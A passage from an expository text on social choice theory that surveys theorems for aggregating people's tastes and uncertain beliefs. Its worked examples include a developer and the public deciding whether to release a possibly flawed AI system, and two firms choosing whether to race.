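The developer's range for the flaw was 0.01 to 0.15 and the public's was 0.05 to 0.30. If both have positive weight, society may use only probabilities p from 0.05 to 0.15. Assume it uses all of these and weights the two parties equally. Full release is then worth 14 − 150p to society, staged release is worth 9 − 19p, and waiting is worth 0.

Staged release is better than waiting throughout the shared range, by 8.05 at p = 0.05 and 6.15 at p = 0.15. Its advantage over full release is 131p − 5, which is 1.55 at p = 0.05 and 14.65 at p = 0.15. Society therefore unambiguously prefers staged release to both alternatives, although the developer and the public had agreed only that it was better than waiting.

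The extra guidance has two sources. Above p = 0.10, both parties prefer staged release. Between 0.05 and 0.10, the developer would do better with full release, but the public's losses outweigh the developer's gains under equal weights. At p = 0.05, the developer gains 2 and the public loses 3.55. If the developer's weight were more than 1.775 times the public's, full release would be better for society at p = 0.05 but worse at the upper end of the range, so society would have no unambiguous preference between full and staged release.

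The result also depends on the public's refusal to consider probabilities below 0.05. Full release is better for society when p is below about 0.038, and the developer considers such values plausible. If the public became more open-minded and accepted 0.03 as possible, society could also take that value seriously. Staged release would then no longer be unambiguously better, and the public would lose its protection against full release.

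Whether society should ignore everything outside the overlap depends on where the ranges came from. If the public has test results that rule out anything below 0.05, and the developer has engineering data that rule out anything above 0.15, then the overlap is what both would believe after sharing their evidence. But people can also have narrow ranges because they are stubborn or have not thought about the alternatives. Gilboa and colleagues, in their paper on no-betting dominance, argue that if each person may be wrong, we can hardly rule out that all of them are. The true probability may then lie outside the overlap, or even outside all their ranges.

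Strangely, the rule can also make the Commission more certain when the two governments disagree more. If the top of the French range for warming fell from 50 to 41 percent, the Commission's range would shrink from 40–50 percent to 40–41 percent. If the top of the French range then fell below 40 percent, the Commission would have no usable probability left.

Mudekereza proves a result about this boundary. Suppose each person has a best estimate and also considers every distribution within some distance of it, on a measure such as relative entropy, and everyone uses the same distance. At one particular distance, the belief sets of the people with positive weight share a single distribution, which is a weighted average of their best estimates. Mudekereza presents this as a way to combine beliefs, but it requires exactly that distance, because at any smaller distance the sets have no distribution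 in common.

### The race when each firm has a range

Suppose the two firms that preferred racing to a licensing deal are now less sure of winning. If q is the probability that firm A wins, the race is worth 22q − 12 to firm A and 10 − 22q to firm B.

Suppose firm A considers any q from 0.4 to 0.7 plausible, and firm B any q from 0.3 to 0.6. Both firms then have a plausible q at which they expect to lose 3.2 from the race, which is 0.4 for firm A and 0.6 for firm B. So neither firm unambiguously prefers the race, and the spurious agreement disappears.

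It would have disappeared for any overlapping ranges. If both firms preferred the race throughout their ranges, they would both prefer it at any value of q in both ranges, but no value of q lets both gain. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, use the same reasoning about two people who bet against each other on whether the stock market will rise by more than ten percent. One needs the probability to be above one half and the other needs it to be below. More generally, Danan and colleagues note that when belief sets are compatible, any unambiguous agreement has at least one shared distribution that supports everyone's preference.

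Gilboa and colleagues show how to recognise agreements like the race without knowing anyone's beliefs. They prove that a probability distribution under which everyone affected would gain exists if and only if, for every way of weighting those people's utilities, the weighted sum rises in at least one state. The race fails this condition because, with equal weights, the firms' total utility falls by 2 whoever wins. Staged release satisfies it when compared with waiting, because both parties gain if the system is sound, so every weighted sum rises in that state.

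Now suppose that A's range for q is 0.65 to 0.75 and B's is 0.25 to 0.35. Each firm still expects to gain at least 2.3 from the race at every probability it finds plausible, so their agreement is unambiguous and the principle requires society to endorse the race. A society that weights the firms equally cannot do so, because the race lowers their total utility in either state. Unequal weights could satisfy this one agreement, but the firms would agree just as firmly on other bets, and by the theorem, society can respect all of these agreements only by ignoring one of the firms.

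So even if each firm tests its preference against its own doubts, the spurious agreement remains unless the two firms have some doubts in common.

Two firms whose ranges don't overlap won't always agree to a particular gamble. If A's range were 0.50 to 0.60 and B's were 0.40 to 0.45, A would expect to lose at q = 0.50 and would not unambiguously prefer the race. But the firms could still find another bet, such as one in which B pays A 0.525 units if A wins and A pays B 0.475 if B wins. This bet is worth q − 0.475 to A and 0.475 − q to B, so each expects to gain at least 0.025 throughout its range. Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2000) established a similar equivalence in *Sharing beliefs*: decision makers with sets of probabilities refrain from betting if and only if their sets have at least one distribution in common.

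Worthwhile bets of this kind may be harder to find when there are many possible states. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) shows that, as the number of states grows, two agents can find a trade that improves welfare by more than a small margin only if at least one of them has a small belief set. This suggests that substantial spurious agreements arise only when someone has fairly definite opinions.

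However, the paper measures the size of a belief set by its volume, which can be misleading when there are many states. If a shape shrinks by 10 percent in each of 100 directions, it keeps less than 0.003 percent of its volume. A belief set could therefore count as small even though it allows almost as much doubt about each state as a set with far more volume.

### One certain person can decide for everyone

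The taste weights control how much each person's gains and losses matter, but a larger positive weight does not give a person's beliefs more influence. Anyone with a positive weight, however small, can exclude a distribution from society's belief set by considering it implausible. A person with a precise belief excludes every other distribution, so society has to adopt that belief exactly.

Suppose that staged release is not available, so society must either wait or release the system to everyone. With equal weights, full release is worth 14 − 150p, which is positive only when p is below about 0.093, so the shared range of 0.05 to 0.15 leaves the choice open. If the developer becomes certain that p is 0.05, society must use that figure, and it prefers full release by 6.5. If instead the public becomes certain that p is 0.15, society must prefer waiting by 8.5. In each case the other party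 still has its doubts and the same taste weight, but its doubts no longer affect the decision.

The person with a precise belief could even be someone whose interests hardly count. If society also included an investor with a thousandth of the developer's taste weight and a precise belief that p is 0.05, it would have to evaluate everybody's gains and losses at that probability. The only alternative under the theorem is to give zero weight to the investor or to anyone whose range excludes 0.05.

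Danan and colleagues describe this as a person forcing their "certitude" on society, and mention that Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker observed a similar pattern in an experiment. Danan and colleagues also show that if every member of a society has precise beliefs, society must have a precise belief too. Mongin's impossibility theorem assumed a society with a single probability distribution, and this result shows that letting society be uncertain does not avoid the impossibility. If two people have different precise beliefs, society still cannot give weight to both.

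Deferring to confident people can make sense, because a narrow range may come from years of testing and a wide one from ignorance. Diluting good evidence with other people's uncertainty would waste it. Mudekereza's social planner also trusts people with smaller belief sets more, out of respect for their confidence. But the intersection rule treats confidence the same whether or not evidence supports it. In the release decision, a developer who had tested the system thoroughly and one who had never considered that it might fail would have the same power to narrow society's range. The rule also gives people a reason to exaggerate their certainty.

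### When some probabilities are more plausible than others

A belief set either includes a probability or excludes it. The developer treats every value of p from 0.01 to 0.15 alike and ignores p = 0.16. Most people would find some values in such a range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, investigates what happens to the theorem when plausibility comes in degrees.

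The model, which José Heleno Faro proposed in 2015, gives each person a function c(p) that is never negative and equals zero for at least one distribution. A person weakly prefers f to g on this condition:

**E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every probability distribution p.**

We can read c(p) as the shortfall the person will overlook at p. The most plausible distributions have c(p) = 0, so f must do at least as well as g there. At less plausible distributions, f may do slightly worse. If c(p) is infinite, the person ignores p. An ordinary belief set is the special case where c(p) is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

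Nakamura proves that if tastes are diverse and society obeys the standard Pareto principle, society's utility must again be a weighted sum of individual utilities. In addition, society may not be less tolerant than any individual, after adjusting for the taste weights:

**c₀(p) ≥ θᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every p.**

Under this condition, society's own function must equal zero for at least one distribution, and cᵢ(p) must also be zero there for everyone with positive weight. So unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible, society has to ignore somebody, even if people's beliefs are otherwise almost the same.

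For example, suppose that the developer's function is 100(p − 0.08)² and the public's is 100(p − 0.10)², so the developer finds 0.08 most plausible and the public finds 0.10 most plausible. Each would overlook a shortfall of only 0.04 at the other's most plausible value, so each takes that value almost as seriously as its own. Suppose society gives both a weight of 1 and adopts the developer's most plausible value, so that c₀(0.08) = 0. This violates the Pareto principle, as a bet that affects only the public shows.

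We can find the bet by drawing the public's function as a curve above the range of probabilities. The region on and above the curve is convex. Society's tolerance at p = 0.08 is zero, which is a point below the curve, so a straight line can separate that point from the region. One such line is 0.19 − 2p, which touches the curve at p = 0.09 and stays below it everywhere else. At p = 0.08 the line's height is 0.03, which is above society's tolerance.

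We can turn the line into a bet whose expected loss at each p is the line's height. The public loses 0.19 if the system is sound and gains 1.81 if it is flawed. The public's tolerance minus this expected loss is (10p − 0.9)², which is never negative, so the public accepts the bet. The developer is indifferent. But at p = 0.08, society expects a loss of 0.03 and has no tolerance for it, so it rejects a bet that nobody opposes. A similar bet for the developer rules out 0.10 as society's most plausible value, and any other choice creates the same problem with a bet for at least one of the parties.

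The full proof works the same way, except that with many states a hyperplane replaces the line, and its coefficients give the payoffs in each state. Taste diversity allows one person to be offered those payoffs while everyone else stays indifferent. Nakamura points out that this argument also gives a simpler proof that the principle implies the intersection rule of Danan and colleagues. The earlier bet that excluded p = 0.20 is a small example, in which 0.175 separates the developer's range from society's probability.

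People in this model can have intransitive preferences, because someone who overlooks a small shortfall in each of two steps may not overlook the combined shortfall. Nakamura lets society's preferences be intransitive too, and the impossibility remains. If society's preferences must be transitive, society must have an ordinary belief set, and everyone with positive weight must consider every distribution in that set most plausible.

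A shared favourite also doesn't guarantee that a given way of combining people's views will work. In an example from Nakamura, two people have the same tolerance, c(p) = 2p, where p is the probability of a particular state. One act is worth 2 to each of them in that state and another is worth 4, and both acts are worth nothing otherwise. Both people are indifferent because their tolerance exactly covers the difference. Society averages their utilities and uses c₀(p) = p, which satisfies the condition above. At p = 1, however, the first act's value plus society's tolerance is 3, which is less than the second act's value of 4, so society does not consider the first act as good as the second.

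How much this matters for robust unanimity depends partly on how people form their ranges. If the developer has no reason to favour any value between 0.01 and 0.15, and the public has no reason to favour any value between 0.05 and 0.30, then c(p) is zero across both ranges, and every value in the overlap, from 0.05 to 0.15, is among the most plausible for both. The difficulty arises when people have a best guess and find other values gradually less plausible the further they are from it, because two such people will rarely have exactly the same best guess.

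Nakamura's principle also protects agreements that are much less robust than those protected by Danan and colleagues' principle. The public accepts the bet above even though it loses at every p below 0.095. At p = 0.08, which the public finds nearly as plausible as its own best guess, the expected loss is 0.03. The public tolerates this loss, but its preference does not hold at every probability it takes seriously. A society could reject such a preference and still respect every agreement that holds without any tolerance.

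A drawback of this reply is that it discards information about which probabilities people find more plausible. In this example, the developer and the public give some weight to every possible p, so an agreement without tolerance would have to hold from p = 0 to p = 1. Even their agreement on staged release over waiting would fail, since both lose from staged release if the system is certain to be flawed. Nakamura leaves open whether a reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle could keep the degrees of plausibility and still give everyone's tastes a positive weight.

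## What guidance remains when people's beliefs have nothing in common?

Suppose further testing narrows the developer's range for a flaw from 0.01–0.15 to 0.01–0.03, while the public's range stays at 0.05–0.30. The two ranges no longer overlap. A society that still wants to respect every unambiguous agreement has to give one party a taste weight of zero, and the choice of party decides the outcome. If only the developer counts, society prefers full release to staged release by at least 2.8 at every probability it may use, whereas it prefers staged release by at least 3.55 if only the public counts.

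Danan and colleagues offer a second principle that avoids excluding either party. It protects only agreements between people who want the same things.

### Agreements between people with the same tastes

Some choices are between two policies that can lead only to the same two outcomes, such as a staged release that succeeds and one that fails. If everyone ranks these outcomes in the same order and prefers the same policy, they must all think that policy is more likely to succeed. Their probabilities may differ widely, but nobody is counting on an outcome that somebody else fears. As Danan and colleagues point out, such an agreement would survive if all the parties added each other's beliefs to their own, whereas the two firms' agreement to race would not.

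Acts are *common-taste acts* when everyone has the same tastes over their possible outcomes. People must agree on how strongly they prefer some outcomes to others as well as on the order, so one person's utilities for those outcomes must match another's after multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Under the *common-taste Pareto principle*, society should prefer one common-taste act to another if everyone unambiguously does.

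Ranking the outcomes in the same order would not be enough. Suppose both parties rank a successful full release first, a successful staged release second and waiting third, but the developer's utilities for these outcomes are 10, 6 and 0, and the public's are 4, 3 and 0. A lottery with a 70 percent chance of a successful full release and a 30 percent chance of the outcome of waiting is worth 7 to the developer and 2.8 to the public. The developer therefore prefers the lottery to a successful staged release, while the public prefers the staged release.

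This difference makes spurious agreement possible. Suppose one policy leads to the lottery if a rival company launches first and to a successful staged release otherwise, and a second policy does the reverse. If the developer expects the rival to launch first and the public does not, both prefer the first policy, but each expects a result that the other would like less.

### The convex-hull rule

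The theorem for this principle does not need taste diversity. It assumes only that there are two outcomes, x and y, such that everybody prefers x to y. Society then satisfies the common-taste Pareto principle if and only if there are taste weights θ₁, …, θₙ, none of them negative and not all of them zero, and a constant γ, such that:

**u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, and P₀ lies inside the convex hull of P₁, …, Pₙ taken together.**

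The *convex hull* contains every distribution that at least one person considers plausible, and all weighted averages of them. In the climate example, the European Commission may use any probability from 10 to 60 percent, even if the French range stops at 30 percent and no longer overlaps with the British one. Danan and colleagues generalise a result that Xiangyu Qu proved in 2015 for people with precise beliefs.

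Under the intersection rule, an investor who was certain that p is 0.05 could impose that figure on everyone. With the hull, the same investor contributes only the point 0.05, which was already included, so the hull doesn't change.

The proof works with the two outcomes that everyone ranks alike:

1. Two certain outcomes are common-taste acts if everyone ranks them the same way, and beliefs play no part in comparing them. This is enough for Harsanyi's theorem to give the weighted sum for u₀.

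2. Rescale each person's utilities, and society's, so that x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. Everyone now has the same utility function u for acts that lead only to x, y or lotteries between them.

3. For these acts, the separation argument behind the intersection rule still works. It shows that for any p₀ in society's belief set, each person i has a distribution pᵢ in their own belief set, and there are numbers λᵢ of zero or more, such that for every state s and every outcome z of this kind:

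   **p₀(s)u(z) = λ₁p₁(s)u(z) + … + λₙpₙ(s)u(z) + c(s).**

4. Write this equation once for x and once for y, and subtract. The term c(s) drops out, which leaves

   **p₀(s) = λ₁p₁(s) + … + λₙpₙ(s).**

   Adding over all the states shows that the λs sum to 1, so p₀ is a weighted average of distributions that individuals consider plausible.

In the proof for the intersection rule, the next step was to isolate one person's probabilities by picking two outcomes that only that person ranked strictly. This is impossible when everyone shares a utility function, because they all rank outcomes the same way, so the equation determines only the average of their probabilities.

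Conversely, if everyone unambiguously prefers f to g and both are common-taste acts, then f does at least as well as g at each pᵢ, measured by a utility function that everyone shares. It therefore does at least as well at any weighted average of the pᵢ.

For example, suppose society considered p = 0.40 plausible, although the hull in the release decision stops at 0.30. The choice is between staged release and a lottery that, whatever the state of the system, gives the outcome of a successful staged release with probability 0.65 and the outcome of a failed one otherwise. Both are common-taste acts. Staged release succeeds with probability 1 − p, which is at least 0.70 for everyone, so both parties prefer it to the lottery. At p = 0.40 it succeeds with probability only 0.60, so society would not agree with them unless it dropped 0.40 from its belief set, as it has to do.

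### The release decision with separate ranges

With the developer's range at 0.01–0.03 and the public's at 0.05–0.30, the hull runs from 0.01 to 0.30 and includes 0.04, which neither party considers plausible. Including 0.04 rules out no preference that the parties share, because expected utilities are linear in p, so a preference that holds at 0.03 and at 0.05 also holds in between.

Suppose society uses the whole hull and equal weights. Staged release is worth 8.81 at p = 0.01 and 3.3 at p = 0.30, so it beats waiting at every value in the hull. But full release is better than staged release when p is below 0.038, and the hull includes values on both sides of that point. Society can therefore rule out waiting but cannot rank the two forms of release.

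Different taste weights would not change either result. Each party gains from staged release at every probability in the hull, so every weighted sum of their utilities rises too. The probability at which society switches between the two forms of release is 0.10 if only the developer counts, about 0.011 if only the public counts, and in between for any other weights. All of these values lie inside the hull.

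The hull rule also gives less guidance than the intersection rule did when the ranges overlapped. The hull of 0.01–0.15 and 0.05–0.30 is again 0.01–0.30, so a society that used the whole hull could not have ranked the two releases then either. But the hull rule does not make society more certain as its members move apart. If the developer's range fell further, the hull would grow.

No two of the three policies form a common-taste pair. The developer, for instance, values waiting at 40 percent of the way from a failed staged release to a successful one, while the public values it at two thirds of the way. The common-taste principle therefore never applies directly to the choice among them. The guidance comes from requiring society to have one coherent preference over all acts, with the same taste weights and the same belief set in every comparison. Agreements on simple bets limit what society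 may believe, and because the belief set stays the same, those limits also apply when society compares policies on which people's tastes differ. Someone who doubts this requirement could respect every common-taste agreement and still rank waiting above staged release.

The rule also lets society overrule people about their own affairs. Suppose the developer is offered a bet that gains it 0.035 if the system is sound, loses it 0.965 if the system is flawed, and affects nobody else. The bet is worth 0.035 − p, which is positive for every p in the developer's range, but a society that considers p = 0.10 plausible need not accept it. The common-taste principle does not apply, because the developer cares about the bet's outcomes and the public is indifferent between them.

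Danan and colleagues say their result would still hold if the definition of common-taste acts ignored the tastes of people a choice doesn't affect. This bet is a counterexample. Under the wider definition, it would involve common-taste acts, so a society that gave the developer any weight would have to accept it, and similar bets would confine society to the developer's range. The hull rule therefore depends on not counting private bets as common-taste acts.

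### Would the parties agree if they shared a belief?

Other economists have let people's tastes differ and examined whether their agreement depends on conflicting beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler call a person *involved* in a choice between f and g if, in at least one state, that person prefers one option's outcome to the other's. They say that f *no-betting Pareto dominates* g if everyone involved prefers f under their own beliefs, and there is at least one probability distribution under which they would all prefer f, even if nobody believes it.

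The race between firms A and B fails this test, because no value of q, the probability that A wins, lets both firms gain. Society therefore does not have to endorse the race, even when A puts q between 0.65 and 0.75 and B puts it between 0.25 and 0.35, where the unambiguous Pareto principle did require society to endorse it.

Gayer and colleagues imagine an authority that approves mergers or financial deals only if the parties can present one belief under which none of them loses. If the payoffs are known, linear programming can quickly find such a belief or show that none exists.

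However, the test is easy to pass because the shared belief can be far-fetched. Suppose the two firms add a third possibility, in which the market is large enough for both to earn 5 from the race. If they both believed that this had a probability of one fifth, and that otherwise each firm had an even chance of winning, the race would be worth 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 to each. The race therefore passes the test, even if both firms are actually sure that the market is too small.

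Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge this with a similar example, in which two investors are each certain of a different state and a third state would make both rich. They still decline to restrict the shared belief to the hull. In another of their examples, two people assign three states the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.325, 0.375), and the belief (0.325, 0.375, 0.3) would justify a trade that both want. This belief lies outside the hull because it makes the second state more likely than the third, while both people think the third is at least as likely as the second. Yet it is so close to what they believe that lying outside the hull seems a poor reason to reject the trade.

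Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test. Under *unanimity Pareto dominance*, everyone involved must prefer f to g under their own beliefs and under each of the others' beliefs. They motivate the two tests with examples of two parents. A mother whose children want to bet against each other may ask them for one consistent story that explains why both expect to gain. A father who advises only his daughter may ask whether she is acting in good faith, since by her own beliefs she may be profiting from the other person's mistake.

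In their example, Ada, an entrepreneur, is willing to work 16 hours a day for three years in return for half the profits of her start-up, which she thinks has a 90 percent chance of success. Babbage, an investor, puts the chance at 30 percent but still finds it worthwhile to supply the million dollars the company needs. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would want it if they both believed Ada's estimate of 90 percent. It fails the unanimity test if Babbage thinks a 30 percent chance does not justify what Ada is giving up.

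Danan and colleagues extend both definitions to belief sets by requiring the preferences to hold at every distribution that people consider plausible, and they order the resulting tests from strictest to weakest. Every common-taste agreement passes the unanimity test, every agreement that passes the unanimity test passes the no-betting test, and every agreement that passes the no-betting test is an unambiguous agreement. The cases discussed so far show that no two of these tests are equivalent. In the table, the developer's range is 0.01–0.03, the public's is 0.05–0.30, and each firm is confident of winning throughout its range.

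| Kind of agreement | Staged release over waiting | Ada's start-up over no deal | Race over licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-taste | No | No | No |
| Unanimity | Yes | No | No |
| No-betting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unambiguous | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the four principles, the unambiguous Pareto principle is the most demanding because it requires society to respect the most kinds of agreement, and the common-taste principle is the least demanding. When people's belief sets share a distribution, every unambiguous agreement also passes the no-betting test, so the unambiguous Pareto and no-betting principles are equally demanding. A society with one coherent preference over all acts respects every common-taste agreement if and only if it respects every agreement that passes the unanimity test. This is because a policy that benefits everyone under each person's beliefs also benefits everyone under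 every weighted average of those beliefs, and these averages make up the hull. Society therefore had to prefer staged release to waiting, even though the two are not common-taste acts.

Danan and colleagues also cite a 2016 result by Alon and Gayer, who characterised the unanimity principle when individuals have precise beliefs and society judges each policy by its worst expected utility over a set of distributions.

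No-betting dominance removes the race, but the impossibility remains if society must be coherent. The developer's private bet, worth 0.035 − p, passes the test because only the developer is involved. So does a private bet for the public worth p − 0.045, which is positive throughout the public's range. A society that gave weight to both parties would have to accept both bets, so its p would have to be both at most 0.035 and at least 0.045, which is impossible.

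Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler avoid this problem because they judge one exchange at a time and do not give society a complete ranking. Their relation is not even transitive. Gayer and colleagues show this with two people who are each certain of a different state. Both people prefer plan h to the status quo, and any shared probability of the first state between 1/3 and 2/5 would justify both preferences. They also both prefer plan f to plan h, which a shared probability between 3/5 and 2/3 would justify. But no shared probability justifies moving directly from the status quo to f, because one person needs it to be above one half and the other below.

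A bet could therefore be accepted in stages. Gayer and colleagues prove that this can't happen if everyone starts fully insured and every step only redistributes existing resources.

The no-betting test may also exclude too much. It represents the shared view by a single probability distribution, and Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that this may be too narrow for people who do not have precise beliefs.

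### When society may call an agreement a mistake

All the tests so far start from a preference that everyone shares. At most, they let society decline to endorse the race. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, allow society to condemn it. They assume that people's beliefs may be distorted and that the policymaker does not know whose are right. An allocation is *belief-neutral inefficient* if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs.

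Slides with the same title by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) illustrate the idea with a bet between two men, Joe and Bob, about a pillow. Joe is 90 percent sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is artificial. The loser will pay the winner $100. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and they will split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = 55 dollars, but together they lose $50 whatever the filling is.

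The race works in the same way. If firms A and B put A's chance of winning at 0.7 and 0.3, the hull runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose the firms can make payments to each other that shift utility one for one. For any q in that range, they could sign the licence and have B pay A 22q − 11, with a negative figure meaning that A pays B. Each firm's expected utility would then be exactly 1 higher than in the race, so the race is belief-neutral inefficient.

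The required payment depends on q, with firm B paying 4.4 if q is 0.7 and firm A paying 4.4 if q is 0.3. At their own beliefs, each firm would want at least 3.4 from the other, so no single payment would persuade both. The licence therefore does not no-betting dominate the race. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler object to calling an option inefficient without naming one alternative that everyone would prefer. Under their test the two firms remain free to race, whereas a regulator using the belief-neutral criterion would have grounds to stop them.

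Brunnermeier and his co-authors also have a version of the criterion for a given set of taste weights, which ranks one option above another if the weighted sum of utilities is higher at every belief in the hull. Danan and colleagues identify this as a special case of their theorem, in which individuals have precise beliefs and society uses the entire hull. Their rule also allows society to use only part of the hull, or even a single distribution in it.

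### Averaging the parties' beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed an earlier solution in their 2004 paper on aggregating beliefs and tastes. It considers only *common-belief acts*, whose outcomes depend only on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Their principle covers policies that depend on a coin toss, for example, but not staged release, because the parties disagree about the chance of a flaw. When individuals and society have precise beliefs, the principle implies that the social utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones, and that the social probability is a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

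The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, as Brandl (2020) explains in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, because common-belief acts work like lotteries with known odds. The result for beliefs is more surprising, but the reason is simple. If all the members give events E and F the same probability, they are indifferent between a bet on E and the same bet on F, so society must be indifferent too. Society's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for it. This dependence must be linear because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

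Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, reach the same kind of averaging from a different condition. Their *belief-proof Pareto condition* restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and they prove that it is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately. If society regards both firms' beliefs about the race as reasonable, their agreement does not count, because under either belief one of them would expect to lose.

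Averaging beliefs settles choices that the hull leaves open. Suppose the developer is certain that p is 0.02 and the public is certain that it is 0.20. With equal taste weights, full release is better only if society's p is below 0.038, so the developer's belief would need about 90 percent of the weight. The theorems do not determine how much weight each belief should get. Brandl adds further axioms, including equal treatment of all individuals, and together they require weighting all beliefs equally and rescaling each individual's utilities to run from 0 to 1. If the outcomes in the payoff table were the only ones possible, the rescaling would count a unit of the developer's utility twice as much as a unit of the public's. Society's p would be 0.11 and the threshold for full release would rise to about 0.053, so staged release would still be better.

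Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, would instead derive the weights from discussion. After each meeting, people replace their beliefs with an average of everyone's, weighted by how much they trust each person. If the developer trusted itself and the public equally, and the public put three quarters of its trust in itself and the rest in the developer, the two would converge on a belief that gives the developer's original figure a weight of one third, which is p = 0.14 in this example. A different updating rule would lead to a different consensus.

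Averaging beliefs can also give different results depending on whether society averages before or after learning new evidence. Suppose a safety test raises an alarm, which it does nine times as often for a flawed system as for a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the developer's probability of a flaw rises from 0.02 to about 0.16 and the public's from 0.20 to about 0.69, which average to 0.42. But if society first averages 0.02 and 0.20 to get 0.11 and then learns of the alarm, it arrives at 0.53. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) raises this general objection and mentions geometric averaging, which Franz Dietrich has studied, as a way to avoid it. A society that uses the whole hull also avoids the problem, because its range goes from 0.02–0.20 to 0.16–0.69 whether it combines the beliefs before or after the alarm.

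Pivato and Tchouante consider another objection more serious, which Mongin and Pivato named *complementary ignorance*. As in Mongin's urn example, people may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has. Suppose a flaw is in one of three modules, X, Y or Z, each equally likely at first. One auditor rules out X, and another rules out Y. Each now gives Z a probability of 0.5, so a society that respects agreement about common-belief acts must do the same. But the auditors' findings together show that the flaw must be in Z.

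The hull rule fails in the same way. Z has a probability of 0.5 under every weighted average of the two auditors' beliefs, so the truth lies outside the hull. If both auditors want to fix the flaw, their options are common-taste acts, and both will prefer a plan with a 60 percent chance of success to one that repairs only Z. People with shared tastes have no conflict of interest, but they may still not have pooled their evidence.

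### Separating ethics from evidence

The principles of Danan and colleagues and of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler each limit society's tastes and beliefs at the same time. Pivato and Tchouante argue that these are two different problems. How much each person's interests should count is an ethical question, while how likely a flaw is depends on evidence, and there is no reason one theorem should settle both.

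One way to deal with the ethical question alone is to use an idea that Henri Poincaré introduced to explain roulette. Consider the sixth decimal place of tomorrow's noon temperature in degrees. People may have very different forecasts, but as long as each forecast is smooth, they will all think this digit is about equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. They will agree even more closely about later decimal places. Events like these are *almost objectively uncertain*, and they can stand in for lotteries even though nobody knows the true odds.

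Pivato and Tchouante require society to respect unanimous preferences only among policies that depend on such events, and only in the limit where differences in belief vanish. Even then, society need not share the preference, but it must not have the opposite one. Under some technical conditions, this weak axiom holds if and only if society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The axiom does not restrict society's beliefs, because people's beliefs do not affect their preferences in the limit. It therefore also avoids complementary ignorance.

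They handle beliefs with a separate axiom that covers only acts with two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. This axiom confines society's belief set to the hull, as in the theorem of Danan and colleagues, and does not restrict utilities. A society can accept either axiom without the other.

The difference would matter if an independent audit put the chance of a flaw at 0.40. A society that accepted only the first axiom would have to weigh the interests of the developer and the public, but it could use the audit's figure. If it also accepted the axiom for two outcomes, it would have to keep its probability of a flaw at or below 0.30 until someone's range changed, because everyone would prefer staged release to the lottery with a 65 percent chance of success. That restriction makes sense if the parties have considered the audit and still reject its figure, but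 it is much harder to defend if they have not read it.

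## Should society also respect shared doubt?

The Pareto principles discussed so far protect only preferences, so they don't protect the judgment of a person who cannot rank two policies. In the original release decision, where the developer's range was 0.01–0.15 and the public's was 0.05–0.30, the public preferred staged release to full release and the developer could not rank them. Yet neither party judged full release at least as good as staged release.

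The unambiguous Pareto principle permits society to disregard this shared doubt. If society settles on p = 0.05 and counts the developer's utility double, it ranks full release first, although neither party was prepared to do so.

The economists Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura propose a principle that would not, in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, a working paper from December 2025. Under their *dual Pareto principle*, if nobody judges f at least as good as g, society should not either:

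**If f ⋡ᵢ g for every person i, then f ⋡₀ g.**

Society may judge f at least as good as g only if at least one person does. If no one does, society still does not have to prefer g, because it may leave the two unranked.

With precise beliefs, someone who does not judge f at least as good as g must prefer g, so the principle only restates the Pareto principle for strict preferences. Someone with a belief set, however, withholds that judgement if g does better under even one plausible probability. Kurata and Nakamura argue that people have a reason for withholding the judgement, and that society should take it into account.

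### Doubt for opposite reasons

Their main example shows what can go wrong. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and it gives Bob −70 in state A and 30 in state B. Both think the probability of state A could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

If r is the probability of state A, the reform is worth 100r − 70 to Ann and 30 − 100r to Bob. Ann expects to gain 10 at r = 0.8, and Bob expects to gain 10 at r = 0.2, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Under the dual principle, society must not judge it so either. But the two utilities add up to −40 at every r, so a society that weights Ann and Bob equally has to rank the status quo above the reform, whatever it believes about A.

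This is spurious unanimity between people with identical belief sets. Ann doubts the status quo because r might be above 0.7, and Bob doubts it because r might be below 0.3. The standard principle avoids the problem here because neither politician unambiguously prefers the reform.

Ann and Bob also have doubts about the reform, because each would lose 50 at the other end of the range. The dual principle therefore applies in both directions and requires society to leave the two policies unranked, even though the reform always takes 70 from one politician to give 30 to the other.

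### Why only one person's tastes can count

The first theorem of Kurata and Nakamura assumes taste diversity. Society then satisfies the dual Pareto principle if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones, as in the earlier theorems, and one of two further conditions holds:

- **Case (a):** There is a nonempty group whose members all have the same precise belief p. Everyone outside the group has a taste weight of zero, and society's belief set contains p.
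- **Case (b):** Everyone except one person has a taste weight of zero, and society's belief set contains that person's whole belief set.

Ann and Bob have a range of probabilities, so only case (b) is possible for them. One of them must therefore be a dictator over tastes, even though they agree completely about what is plausible.

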